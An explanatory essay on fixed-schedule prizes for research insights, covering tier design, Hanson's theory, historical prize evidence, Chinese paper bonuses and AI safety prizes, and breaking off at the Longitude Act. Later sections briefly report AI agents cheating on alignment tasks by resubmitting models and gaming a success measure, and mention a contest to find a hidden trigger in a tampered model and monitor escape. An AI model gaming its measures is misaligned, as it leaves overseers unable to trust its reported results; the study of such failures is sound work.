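# Fixed-schedule prizes for research insights: setting tiers, valuing discoveries and judging them afterwards

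## What a fixed schedule of prizes is and what problem it addresses

A fixed-schedule prize is a funder's promise, made before the work begins, to pay set sums for insights according to their importance, whoever has them. The funder publishes a list of tiers, each pairing a level of importance with a sum of money. An idea that changes how a whole field works might earn ten times as much as a useful new idea. The funder names the field but does not specify the idea or choose who will look for it. When someone submits an idea, judges decide which tier it reaches, and the funder pays the sum for that tier.

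Supporters of fixed-schedule prizes want to use them for research whose best results nobody can describe in advance. Much of the recent interest comes from people who fund work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Progress in some parts of alignment research can be measured, but many of the ideas that researchers value are conceptual, such as a better way of stating the problem or an argument that a popular approach cannot work. The hard part of paying for these ideas is judging how important they are.

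### Grants, prizes and payment after the fact

Grants fund most university science. A researcher writes a proposal, a panel of other researchers reads it, and an agency pays for the work before anyone knows what will come of it. Paying for effort in advance like this is called push funding. All prizes are a form of pull funding, which pays for results.

An inducement prize is a prize that a funder announces in advance to encourage work that meets a stated goal, usually a single one. One such prize went to the first human-powered flight across the English Channel, an achievement that could be verified without a committee of experts.

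A recognition prize rewards past work without any advance promise to reward that kind of work. The committee for the Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, chooses from what physicists have already done and doesn't announce beforehand which kinds of discovery will earn the money.

Retroactive funding is a broader term for any payment for work after its results are known, whether or not anyone promised a sum beforehand. A foundation that reads last year's papers and sends cheques to the people whose work proved most useful is funding retroactively, even if the cheques come as a surprise.

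The fixed-schedule prize combines features of all of these except the grant. The funder commits in advance, as with the Channel flight, and the judges assess finished work, as the Nobel committee does. Unlike the Channel prize's sponsor, the funder doesn't need to know what a winning entry will look like. Researchers can also look up what a discovery of a given importance would earn, which they can't do with a Nobel, and can plan around that figure or persuade an employer to.

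### Hanson's dilemma

The scheme addresses an old problem, which Robin Hanson (1993) describes in *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus*. A "relatively ignorant patron" wants to buy progress without also paying for incompetence or laziness. The patron can watch the researchers at work, write a contract that pays only for results, or rely on somebody else's judgement. Hanson calls the third option piggybacking, and it describes most peer review of proposals, in which the patron hopes that the reviewers know the field and share the patron's aims. Hanson fears that reviewers come to favour insiders and the topics insiders like, and that a patron will struggle to notice this when the reviewers have few explicit criteria to follow.

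Prizes look like the cure, since they come closest to a contract. But somebody has to write down what wins.

A patron can offer a prize in advance for a specific accomplishment whose value is foreseeable. Hanson's example is the Human Genome Project, which the government might have funded by offering a sum per base pair to the first group to sequence each part of the genome. Judges then have little room for favouritism, because it is awkward to refuse a prize to someone who has plainly met the published criteria. The patron also does not have to guess when, or whether, anyone will succeed. If nobody wins, the patron has only spent effort defining and advertising the prize and tied up some assets.

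Often, though, a patron has a goal but doesn't know which accomplishment would serve it. Eighteenth-century patrons in this position offered prizes for the best paper on a topic by a certain date and let an academy choose the winner. The judges sometimes recognised one another's handwriting and played favourites. Naming the accomplishment in advance keeps judges honest but excludes discoveries that nobody foresaw. The latitude judges need to reward those discoveries can hide bias.

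Hanson's own solution is the information prize. The patron names a question that people can expect to settle eventually, such as how far the seas will rise under given greenhouse emissions, and pays for an automatic broker that trades in claims on the possible answers. Suppose each claim on answer A pays $1 if A proves correct, and the broker offers 1,000 claims at 50 cents each, 1,000 at 55 cents, and so on up to 95 cents. A researcher who discovers that A is correct buys all 10,000 claims for $7,250 and collects $10,000 once judges settle the question. The $2,750 profit is the prize, and the patron knew from the start that the broker could lose no more than that on these offers.

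The design lets several researchers each push the price part of the way and take part of the profit, so the judges have to rule only on the answer, not on who contributed what. Researchers can also profit without waiting decades for the verdict, by selling their claims to anyone they have convinced. In 1993 the main obstacle was that betting laws in most of the world forbade such trading.

A deeper obstacle for conceptual research is that somebody must word the question and list its possible answers before the work is done, while a good deal of valuable insight consists in finding a better question. Hanson lets the patron include "too vague to judge" among the answers, so a trader could profit by showing that a question was confused, but the mechanism doesn't pay anyone for finding a better one.

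### What fixing the sums changes

A funder can also try to avoid the same dilemma by publishing a schedule of importance, which fixes the prize amounts and how important a discovery must be to win each one. The schedule leaves the content of the discovery open, so a result that nobody foresaw can win. The judges decide only how important the work is, not how much to pay, and the public can compare their verdict with the published description of the tier.

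This limits the judges' discretion but doesn't remove it. The one judgement they still make can leave as much room for bias as Hanson worried about, depending on how tightly the tier descriptions constrain it.

Hanson gives some reasons to think that this judgement is easier than the one grant reviewers face. There should be less room for bias when more time has passed and when the evaluation comes further downstream from the research, so paying per citation should be better than paying per publication, which should be better than paying for proposals. There may also be less room for bias when the contribution is large, so "things like the Nobel prize might be safer funding mechanisms". Hanson offers no data for these conjectures. If they are right, the top tiers of a schedule are easier to judge fairly than the bottom tiers, where most claims will presumably fall.

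Hanson gives a reason for funders to keep the lower tiers. Big advances rest on many small ones, and if only the big ones win prizes, researchers may repeat the small ones in secret, without knowing that a rival has already done the work.

### Why alignment funders became interested

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a long-standing pessimist about advanced AI, took questions from an invited group. In the transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a guest asks about the recent growth of the AI safety community, and his reply begins "Very grim". He says that people choose projects they know will succeed and yield a publishable paper, and that this rules out real research at the first step. He adds that more money would not obviously help "because it just produces more low-quality work".

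The guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to different guesses about how much time remains and how hard alignment is. Anyone designing a schedule faces the same dispute, because it affects whether the lower tiers are worth paying for. As evidence about the field, the remark is one person's judgment from five years ago. Yudkowsky named a few exceptions but gave no count of good and bad papers.

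Yudkowsky made the complaint more sharply in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He argued that the field has no "recognition function" for telling real progress from the rest, so a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He thought paying $5 million each to proven geniuses from other fields would also fail, because neither they nor the funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He had more hope, though "not significant hope", in separating advance payments to people who seem likely to do good work from a credible promise to pay large sums afterwards to anyone who does it.

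A promise to reward progress is worth very little if nobody can recognise progress. The promise makes sense only if progress becomes easier to recognise after some years, or if a few people can already recognise it and the funder can find them.

Holden Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, when he wrote *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. Karnofsky (2022) asked what alignment result or product would merit a prize of $1 billion. He thought funders would be excited to launch such a prize if somebody designed it well, but designing it would be difficult. The rules would have to exclude spurious wins and still make clear to entrants what to aim for. The funder would then have to promote the prize, guide the entrants and judge their entries. Karnofsky wanted the intellectual work of deciding what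 deserved a reward to come first.

Others have also found it hard to specify in advance what a prize should reward. The Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prizes offer $1 million for each of seven famous problems, and in June 2022 participants in a forum discussion, *If there was a millennium equivalent prize for AI alignment*, considered what the equivalent might be. One seriously proposed giving the million dollars to whoever clearly defined the alignment problem. Another agreed that a definition would take the field most of the way to a solution. On this view, a funder who could specify the accomplishment would already have much of what the prize was meant to buy.

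Some prize designers looked for ways around the difficulty of judging importance. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, listed past works that would have qualified for one of its 2022 awards. In early 2024, *Proposal for an AI safety prize* suggested basing awards on whether companies adopt an idea. An idea would earn a smaller award if a company built it into a product close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human breadth), and a larger one if it went into AGI itself. This leaves judges less to decide, but it makes importance depend on what companies choose to use, and a sound idea that no company adopts would earn nothing.

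By 2026, far more money was expected. That year Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, ran an essay contest on how to manage it. Its announcement of the winners, *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, quotes an essay's estimate of how much the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away. Each has pledged 80% of their wealth. At the company's valuation when the essay appeared, that came to about $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion in total, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its entire history. The total changes with the company's valuation, and the pledges don't commit the money to alignment. Even so, a small fraction of it would fund many prizes of a size that seemed unrealistic in 2021.

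In July 2026 Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, argued that prizes might suit these new donors especially well. A donor whose investments are growing fast gains by paying later, perhaps by a factor of more than two, and by then AI systems may be able to help with the judging. A reader replied that paying later helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the researcher does. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year, and the donor has saved nothing. The reply seems right, but it leaves out that a researcher with rent to pay rarely has a donor's investment opportunities, which makes the delay even worse for the researcher.

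Delaney doubted that anyone could specify a solution to alignment, or even part of one, in enough detail for a technical prize. Delaney could imagine a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, paid when a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with great confidence that someone had solved the problem. But much of the progress would probably come in increments, which a single prize at the end would not reward well. A schedule with several tiers is one natural way to reward them.

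### A specimen schedule

The schedule below is an invented example, meant to make the discussion concrete. Its figures are not recommendations.

| Tier | Value of the insight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 to 10 units | $100,000 |
| Middle | 10 to 100 units | $1 million |
| Upper | 100 to 1,000 units | $10 million |

One unit is the value of the smallest insight that earns a prize, and an insight whose value falls exactly on the boundary between two tiers goes into the higher one. Value here means counterfactual value, which is the difference the insight made compared with what would have happened without it. If a second group would have published the same idea a month later, the funder should value only the benefit of having it a month earlier. The prize also has a counterfactual value, which may be zero because the winner might have done the work anyway.

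Each tier covers a tenfold range because judges who cannot tell an insight worth 30 units from one worth 40 may still be able to tell 30 from 300. The drawback is that a tier pays less per unit for its more valuable insights. Insights worth 10 and 99 units both earn $1 million, which is $100,000 per unit for the first but only about $10,000 per unit for the second.

### Price level, ranking and boundary

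The usual objection to any such table is that its numbers are arbitrary. Here, a valuation is arbitrary if something unrelated to the work's worth could have changed the payment, such as which judges sat or which number they saw first. Valuations can be arbitrary in several ways, which cause different problems.

Tripling every payment in the specimen schedule would raise the price level but leave each insight in the same tier and the same order. Nobody knows what one unit is worth in dollars, so a funder who has just read about billion-dollar prizes may well set higher payments than one who has spent the morning approving small grants. Setting the level too high wastes money, and setting it too low draws too little effort. Even a wrong level still treats all claimants alike, and they can see it before they start.

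An arbitrary ranking is worse for the claimants, because changing the prize amounts can't fix it. If two equally qualified panels would rank insights P and Q in opposite orders, the researchers' incomes depend on which panel they happen to get.

The boundary between tiers can be arbitrary even when everyone agrees on the order. Suppose the middle tier covers insights worth 10 to 100 units, and P is worth 11 and Q is worth 9. Every panel might rank P slightly ahead, yet P earns $1 million and Q earns $100,000, and a panel with a slightly stricter standard for the middle tier would have paid $100,000 for each. Small errors near a boundary can also change a prize tenfold. If judges' estimates can be off by a factor of two in either direction, an insight worth between 20 and 50 units stays in the middle tier, but one worth 15 may drop to $100,000 and one worth 60 may rise to $10 million.

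Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others. For instance, a funder might try to make the boundary between tiers steadier by naming a past work in the schedule as an anchor, to show what a tier requires. Judges could then ask whether a new insight matters as much as the anchor did, which is a more definite question than whether it is worth 10 units. But someone would still have to decide whether work of that importance should earn $1 million or $300,000.

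## Deciding which research a prize can draw out

Before setting any of these sums, a funder has to decide whether a prize suits the research. Economists broadly agree about when prizes should do better than grants, but the evidence from real prizes is more limited and harder to interpret.

### When paying for results beats paying for effort

A prize makes the most sense when the funder can't tell who will succeed. If the likely winner is obvious, hiring that person is simpler. Delaney points out that applicants often know things about their own chances that they can't credibly convey to a grant-maker. A prize lets them act on that knowledge without convincing anyone first.

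Results should also be easier to check than to produce. Delaney's example is mathematics, where verifying a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Policy research is a bad fit because judging whether an idea is good can be harder than coming up with it.

Researchers also have to support themselves until the money arrives. Suppose a project costs $80,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the $1 million tier of the specimen schedule. It brings in $100,000 on average, so it is worth doing, but nine times out of ten the researcher loses $80,000. A postdoc can't absorb such losses the way a laboratory with fifty such projects can.

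Hanson (1998), in *Patterns of Patronage*, derives similar conditions from the standard theory of hiring people whose ability and effort are hard to observe. Paying for results suits patrons who dislike risk and can specify what they want, provided the researchers have capital and can bear the risk. Paying for effort suits patrons who can monitor the work cheaply and already know whom to hire. For researchers without capital, Hanson suggests that universities could pay up front for the rights to any later winnings, which would shift the risk to the university, as it falls on the laboratory with fifty projects.

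A prize suits a funder who knows what success is worth but not who will achieve it. Brian Wright's 1983 article *The Economics of Invention Incentives* compared prizes with patents and research contracts. As Khan (2015) explains in *Inventing Prizes*, Wright found that the choice depends on how much less the funder knows than the inventor. If the funder can't work out an invention's value and cost, patents tend to do better, because the market sets the reward. Patents are little help to someone funding alignment ideas, since nobody can patent an argument that a popular approach will fail. The funder still has to decide what that argument is worth.

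Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, think grants are the better choice for much early-stage research. They mean work whose benefit to society exceeds what its discoverer could earn from it, and whose solution nobody can specify in advance. They contrast such work with a better film-recommendation algorithm, for which Netflix announced a $1 million prize in 2006. Netflix could supply a large dataset and score every entry with a single number, and more than 2,000 teams competed. But Khan notes that Netflix later reported only limited benefit from the winning code, partly because its market had changed.

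A fixed schedule partly avoids this objection because it does not specify what an insight must be about, but judges still have to recognise which insights are important. Azoulay and Li describe a bacterium with unusually robust enzymes, which publicly funded microbiologists discovered in Yellowstone National Park and reported in 1969. In the 1980s those enzymes made possible the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method for copying DNA. A panel judging the discovery in 1975 would probably have placed it in the bottom tier or given it no prize.

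### Why the most novel work may need a reward

Grants and prizes may also draw out different kinds of research. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) models how researchers choose questions and gives a reason why grants alone may leave them too cautious.

In the model, questions lie along a line, and neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers. Once somebody has answered one question, people can guess the answers to nearby ones, but their guesses become less accurate with distance. A guess is useful only if its uncertainty, measured as a variance, is below a threshold *q*.

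Now suppose a researcher answers a question at distance *d* beyond the edge of what people know. For distances up to 4*q*, the answer adds

value = *d* − *d*²/(6*q*).

An answer very close to existing knowledge adds little, because people could nearly have guessed it. A very distant answer leaves questions in between whose answers nobody can guess well. The value peaks when 1 − *d*/(3*q*) = 0, or *d* = 3*q*, and the answer is then worth 1.5*q*.

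More distant questions are harder, so researchers who bear their own costs stop short of 3*q*. A grant that lowers those costs moves them closer to 3*q* but can't move them past it, because a researcher who earns only the immediate value of an answer would stop there even if research were free.

Society may want someone to go further. Suppose *q* = 1 and the second researcher will venture only 2.2 beyond the edge. If the first researcher goes out to 3, the two answers add 1.50 and 1.39, or 2.89 in total. If the first researcher goes out to 5.5, that answer alone is worth only 1.18. But the second researcher can then do best by answering the question halfway back, which leaves two stretches of 2.75, each worth 1.49, or 2.98 in total. The second researcher is also more likely to succeed, since questions between two known answers are easier.

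Carnehl and Schneider call the long first step a moonshot. In this example, the first researcher gives up about a fifth of the immediate value, and the benefit comes through other people's work. In an earlier version of their paper, *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), they considered a funder who could use both grants and prizes, and found that grants alone could not achieve the best level of novelty. The discussion in the later version is less specific about the remedy. Researchers need rewards that reflect what their findings do for later work, and citations that count towards promotion might serve as well as prizes. Going further is not always better, since an answer too remote from existing knowledge gives the next researchers nothing to build on.

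Gans (2026), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, objects that moonshots are only a second-best solution. In a two-period version of the model with costless research, an ideal planner would never jump ahead and then fill the gap. This is consistent with the arithmetic above. If the second researcher also went 3 beyond the edge, the total would be 3.00, which is higher than with the moonshot. The moonshot makes up for later researchers who stop short because of their costs, and a funder might do as well by covering those costs with grants. Carnehl and Schneider report numerical results in which moonshots remain worthwhile even when the planner accounts for research costs, so the disagreement is mostly about how to describe the remedy.

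Under the model, judges who scored the two first steps at publication would value the moonshot at 1.18 and the ordinary advance at 1.50. Those scores would be right about immediate value, but a schedule that paid by them would reward researchers for avoiding moonshots. A prize encourages novelty in the way the model requires only if the judges count what later researchers did with the work.

### What past prizes achieved

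Prizes were once a common way to fund science, but grants later displaced them. Historians of science have mostly treated this as progress. Hanson tested another explanation, that the kinds of patron who like grants became more common.

Hanson's data came from James McClellan's survey of 135 scientific societies of the eighteenth century. Of these, 47 paid for results through prizes or medals and 20 paid for effort through salaries, pensions or expeditions, with 15 doing both. Hanson built a statistical model that predicted how a society paid from its focus on science and the type of its patrons. He then applied it to an imaginary society resembling a modern science agency, devoted entirely to science and funded by a national or provincial government not led by a single ruler. If such a society paid for results or effort at all, the model gave an 83% chance that it paid only for effort. With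 a private patron instead, the chance was 4.5%.

The model, based on eighteenth-century habits, thus predicts today's reliance on grants. But it rests on very little data, since only five of the societies paid for effort alone and only nine had the relevant kind of government patron. Hanson also had to assume that patrons shaped the form of payment rather than the reverse.

He suspects that the leaders of scientific societies preferred grants because grants gave them more discretion over the money. In 1831 the founder of the British Association for the Advancement of Science announced a plan for prize competitions. The Association's leaders set up grants instead, and most of the money went repeatedly to the same ten insiders. KEI's *Robin Hanson on “Why Grants Won Over Prizes in Science”* (2007), a summary of a talk, gives an earlier example of outsiders wanting prizes. In 1651 physicians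 excluded from the English universities proposed a cash prize for whichever side saved more patients in a controlled test, but the university physicians declined.

As Hanson says, this only weakens the argument that science tried prizes and rightly gave them up. It does not show that prizes work better.

Khan is much more critical. She studied prizes for inventions in Britain, France and the United States, and found that judges often rewarded the wrong things. Her largest sample covers about 20,000 entries to nineteenth-century industrial fairs in American cities. The judges aimed to reward novelty and ingenuity, but the factors Khan measured explained almost none of the variation in awards. The best predictor was the exhibitor's wealth. Judges gave medals for neatness, cheapness and overcoming a physical handicap. Fewer than 40% of Britain's most eminent inventors ever received a prize.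 An elite education doubled their chance of winning one, while technical training made no significant difference.

Prize funds also went unspent. By 1820 the French Society for the Encouragement of National Industry had awarded only 41.6% of the 184,000 francs it had offered, sometimes because nobody entered. In London, the Royal Society of Arts refused prizes to patented inventions. Khan's later study of several thousand of the society's awards, *Prestige and Profit* (2017), found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually took out patents and ignored the prizes, so the medals went to lesser inventions.

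That last failure might matter less for alignment theory, where researchers can't choose a patent instead of a prize, but well-paid jobs at AI companies could draw away the strongest candidates in much the same way. The fairs are the more worrying precedent. Their judges were told in general terms to reward merit, which is roughly what judges would have to do under a schedule of importance, and personal wealth predicted the results better than anything about the inventions did.

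The best evidence for prizes comes from English farming. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the annual competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, in which the society received 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards. The society published its list of prizes a year ahead but also let judges give extra awards to unexpected inventions, so it combined fixed targets with some of the openness of a recognition prize.

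Brunt and colleagues matched the competitions with British patents and found that patenting rose in the categories that had prizes. That could simply mean that the society chose categories where invention was already active. But between 1856 and 1872 the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle, which was unlikely to match the timing of invention by coincidence. The effects of money and gold medals were even larger in those years. The researchers also found no sign that inventors were merely switching between categories.

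Khan cites the same society as a failure. She relies partly on Samuel Sidney, who studied prizes for ten years in the nineteenth century and concluded that they encouraged machines "no better than toys" for practical purposes. The two accounts conflict on whether the society's prizes did any good, but Brunt and colleagues ask whether announcing a prize led to more patents, including patents that inventors paid to renew, while Khan and Sidney ask whether prizes produced the most important inventions. A prize could easily lead to more useful improvements to the plough without leading to the tractor.

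The judging also differed. Juries at the American fairs looked at exhibits and deliberated in private, while the agricultural society's engineers tested reaping machines on a working farm and used a purpose-built instrument to measure the pull each plough required. If good testing explains the society's better results, those results offer limited reassurance about judging conceptual work, which can't be tested in the field.

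In a wider evidence review for Open Philanthropy, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found only one study, the one by Brunt and colleagues, that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on the amount of innovation. In one version of their analysis, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents. The reviewers trusted the direction of this effect but doubted that much could be learned about modern prizes from Victorian farm machinery.

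The review found stronger evidence for recognition prizes. One study it covered, by Jin, Ma and Uzzi, examined 405 scientific prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. In the five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics had about 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers than similar topics that had won nothing. This extra activity doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and another study in the review found that researchers working close to a prizewinner lost attention. Still, a prize seems able to change what a field works on after the award, even if the promise of money had no effect beforehand.

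Rethink Priorities also found only a weak link between the size of a cash prize and the work it draws out. Brunt and colleagues had found that medals mattered more than money, perhaps because the cash awards were small. The average award covered about a third of the price of a single machine, while a medal was excellent advertising. Results from such small awards can't show whether $10 million would attract a mathematician to alignment, but they do suggest that a funder should care about who endorses a prize as well as how much it pays.

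### Work that a prize leaves out

A prize can draw out the work it rewards and still leave a field worse off. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how in their 1991 article *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. When an employer can measure only some of an employee's duties, paying more for those duties draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose a researcher splits a 40-hour week between developing her own ideas and mentoring junior colleagues. Each activity has diminishing returns, with *t* hours producing √*t* units of value. She cares equally about both and spends 20 hours on each, which produces 4.47 units of value from each activity, or 8.94 in total.

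A funder then offers a prize that doubles her personal reward for ideas. Her best split is now 32 hours on ideas and 8 on mentoring. Her output of ideas rises to 5.66 units, but mentoring falls to 2.83, and the total drops to 8.49. Anyone who counted only the ideas would report a 26% improvement. If the prize also made her work longer, she would need to work more than 44 hours a week to bring the total back to its original level, even before counting the cost of the prize.

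Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when unmeasured duties matter, an employer may do best to offer only weak incentives for the measured ones, or even a flat salary. The employer could also give the two kinds of duty to different people. A funder could do this by paying some researchers salaries to teach and maintain tools while others compete for prizes.

Mentoring is the clearest case of work that a fixed-schedule prize rewards poorly. If a student has the winning insight, the student gets the prize, and judges will struggle to say how much a supervisor contributed over three years of conversations. The prize also rewards shared tools poorly, because a program that a hundred researchers use to test AI systems may be worth more than most papers but isn't an insight. Azoulay and Li argue that grants suit training and research infrastructure because a funder can support them without tying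 the money to a particular result.

Negative results fare a little better, because a schedule can reward a demonstration that a popular approach can't work, perhaps at a high tier. Most negative results are smaller, such as when somebody tries a method for two months, it fails, and a short note would save three other people from repeating the work. Each note may be worth too little to earn a prize, even though the notes may be very valuable together.

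Slow conceptual work loses out because modest ideas provide a more reliable income. A researcher who could reliably produce four lower-tier ideas a year would earn $1.6 million over four years. If she instead spent those years on one hard problem, with a one-in-five chance of winning the $10 million tier, she would earn more on average, $2 million, but would have a four-in-five chance of earning nothing. Many people with a family would choose the modest ideas. The top tier has to pay enough to outweigh that risk, or the funder has to support the researcher while she works.

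### Paying by the paper in China

In 1998 Hanson suggested that paying researchers for each published paper was a feasible way to bring back prizes. Chinese universities were already trying it. They announced the sums in advance and paid anyone on their staff who met the condition. Their payments are probably the largest test so far of set prices for research.

Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu collected 168 of these policies from 100 universities for their 2017 article *Publish or Impoverish*. A single paper in an internationally indexed journal could earn from $30 to $165,000. The average payment for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* rose from about $26,000 in 2008 to nearly $44,000 in 2016, several times a typical professor's annual salary. A paper in *PLOS ONE*, which publishes far more articles and doesn't select them for importance, earned about $1,000. These price lists were in effect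 tiered schedules, and journal editors decided which tier a paper reached.

China's output grew greatly, and in 2016 it overtook the United States for the first time, with about 426,000 science and engineering articles by the US National Science Foundation's count. The growth can't all be due to the bonuses, because China was also spending far more on research, training more scientists and basing promotions on publication counts.

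*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan, 2011) comes closer to isolating the effect of cash by comparing submissions to *Science* across countries. Countries that introduced cash bonuses submitted more papers but did not have more accepted. Reforms that tied careers to publication were associated with more accepted papers. Cash seems to have encouraged researchers to try their luck at *Science* with work they would otherwise have sent elsewhere.

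There was also fraud. In 2017 the publisher Springer retracted 107 papers from the journal *Tumor Biology*, nearly all by authors in China, because of faked peer reviews. Hospitals often required publications for promotion, so the bonuses were only one of several incentives to cheat.

In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash rewards for papers and to stop relying on counts of indexed papers when they hired and promoted staff. Evaluators were to judge each researcher by reading a few representative works instead. The ministries had concluded that paper counts were distorting the research.

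An alignment funder who judged insights directly would avoid the worst of this, since the journal a paper appeared in would not affect the prize. Researchers would still have an incentive to split their work into small pieces. In the specimen schedule, an insight worth 9 units earns $100,000, but nine insights worth 1 unit each earn $900,000. A researcher with one good idea would therefore gain by publishing it as nine, unless the judges could combine related claims.

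### The case for and against AI safety prizes

Delaney's July 2026 essay applies much of this reasoning to AI safety. Delaney values prizes for their publicity as well as their advantages for donors with fast-growing investments. A prestigious prize can attract much more effort than its cash would justify, which fits what Brunt and colleagues found about medals. Some researchers also worry that accepting money from employees of AI companies could harm their reputation. They might worry less if the money came as a prize awarded by independent judges under clear rules.

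The same publicity makes prizes a poor fit for sensitive work. A funder may want to know how an AI system could escape its monitors, but not want to publicly invite everyone to find out. A $1 million prize also gives competing alignment researchers a reason to hold back early results, failed attempts and useful software that they might otherwise share.

Rivals who keep secrets will repeat one another's work. Some repetition is useful, because any one team may fail, but a large prize can attract far too many teams. Suppose a result is worth $10 million, an attempt costs $1 million, and each team has an independent 30% chance of success. A fourth team raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 66% to 76%, which is just worth its cost, but a fifth team would add less than it costs. If the prize is the full $10 million and goes at random to one of the successful teams, nine teams will find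 it worth entering. The expected gain to society, after costs, falls from $3.6 million with four teams to $0.6 million with nine.

Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, provided the winners share those results. The lower tiers of a schedule could serve as these prizes, as Hanson's argument for keeping those tiers also implies. Delaney would also combine prizes with grants, to help researchers who are too poor or too cautious to gamble on winning.

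A prize may also pull people away from better work elsewhere, especially if it is for a named problem. A schedule that covers a whole field lets researchers choose their topic, although they may still drift towards whatever the judges are known to like. Delaney similarly warns that, with expert judges, entrants may try to look good instead of being good.

Delaney ranks areas of AI safety by how well they suit prizes, and puts technology for verifying how people use computer chips first. A funder could describe a working device in detail and promise to buy a certain number. AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned, comes somewhere in the middle, since entrants could compete to catch a misbehaving model within a fixed computing budget. Solutions to some interpretability problems, which concern what happens inside a model, are also easy to check. The trading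 firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model that Jane Street had tampered with. Delaney ranks alignment and policy research near the bottom.

Delaney's ranking follows how precisely somebody can state the goal, which makes sense for ordinary inducement prizes. But a fixed schedule would be most useful in the areas near the bottom, where checking is hardest, because in the areas at the top a funder can name the accomplishment and has little need for tiers of importance.

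### When AI can do the measurable work

AI systems have recently begun to take over some of the research whose results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that already had public tests, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, and tested them for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results and built on one another's code.

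The agents reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, while largely preserving the models' other abilities.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the problems. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

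The contest favored the agents, because they could keep trying while the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat. But being able to make that many attempts is a real advantage, and it was cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, compared with $150 for a researcher. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents human ideas to start from, the agents did no better.

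Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes another experiment that points to the same conclusion. Agents worked for 800 cumulative hours on a single measurable problem and recovered 97% of a performance gap, at a cost of about $18,000. The lowest tier of the specimen schedule would pay for that experiment five times over.

So for alignment problems with a good test, the traditional case for prizes has quickly become much weaker. A funder may no longer need a prize to find out who can solve these problems, because it can often run the agents itself. A prize might still attract people with better agents or more computing power, but the funder would largely be paying a mark-up for machine time.

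The agents did not supply the test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. They also point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to improve against. Someone who identifies a dangerous failure that nobody had thought to measure, and shows how to measure it, may now contribute more than someone who raises a score. A fixed schedule could reward that kind of insight without the organisers knowing in advance what it would be.

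Agents can also produce conceptual arguments, but these are hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many important alignment tasks are hard to supervise, and that automated research could look compelling while containing critical errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Agents sometimes cheat even on measurable tasks. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, though none of it affected the methods they reported. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a case study from the research group Arcadia Impact, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent part of a run gaming its measure of success.

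Prizes work best when checking a submission takes less work than producing it, and AI is making this less true of conceptual work. An agent can write a plausible argument for a few dollars, while an expert may still need a day to find the flaw in it. A funder who promised $100,000 for every useful new idea could receive thousands of submissions, most of them worthless in ways that are hard to spot. The Royal Agricultural Society dealt with a milder form of this problem by charging non-members a fee to enter a machine. It refunded the fee if the judges found the machine to be new, even if it didn't work.

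## Defining tiers by a measurement or a named problem

A funder can make judging easier by tying each tier to a measurement, such as how accurately a method finds a ship's position, or to a named problem, such as an unproved conjecture. Judges can then check a claim against the published condition without deciding how much the work matters. The funder makes that decision in advance by choosing the measurement or problem, and may choose badly.

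### The Longitude Act of 1714

A navigator in 1714 could find a ship's latitude from the height of the sun, but had no reliable way to find its longitude, the position east or west, once land was out of sight. In July of that year the British Parliament promised rewards for a method, in three tiers:

| Error allowed on a voyage to the West Indies | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 degree (60 nautical miles) | £10,000 |
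| 2/3 of a degree (40 nautical miles) | £15,000 |
| 1/2 of a degree (30 nautical miles) | £20,000 |

AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) puts the reward at about $5.7 million in 2022 money.

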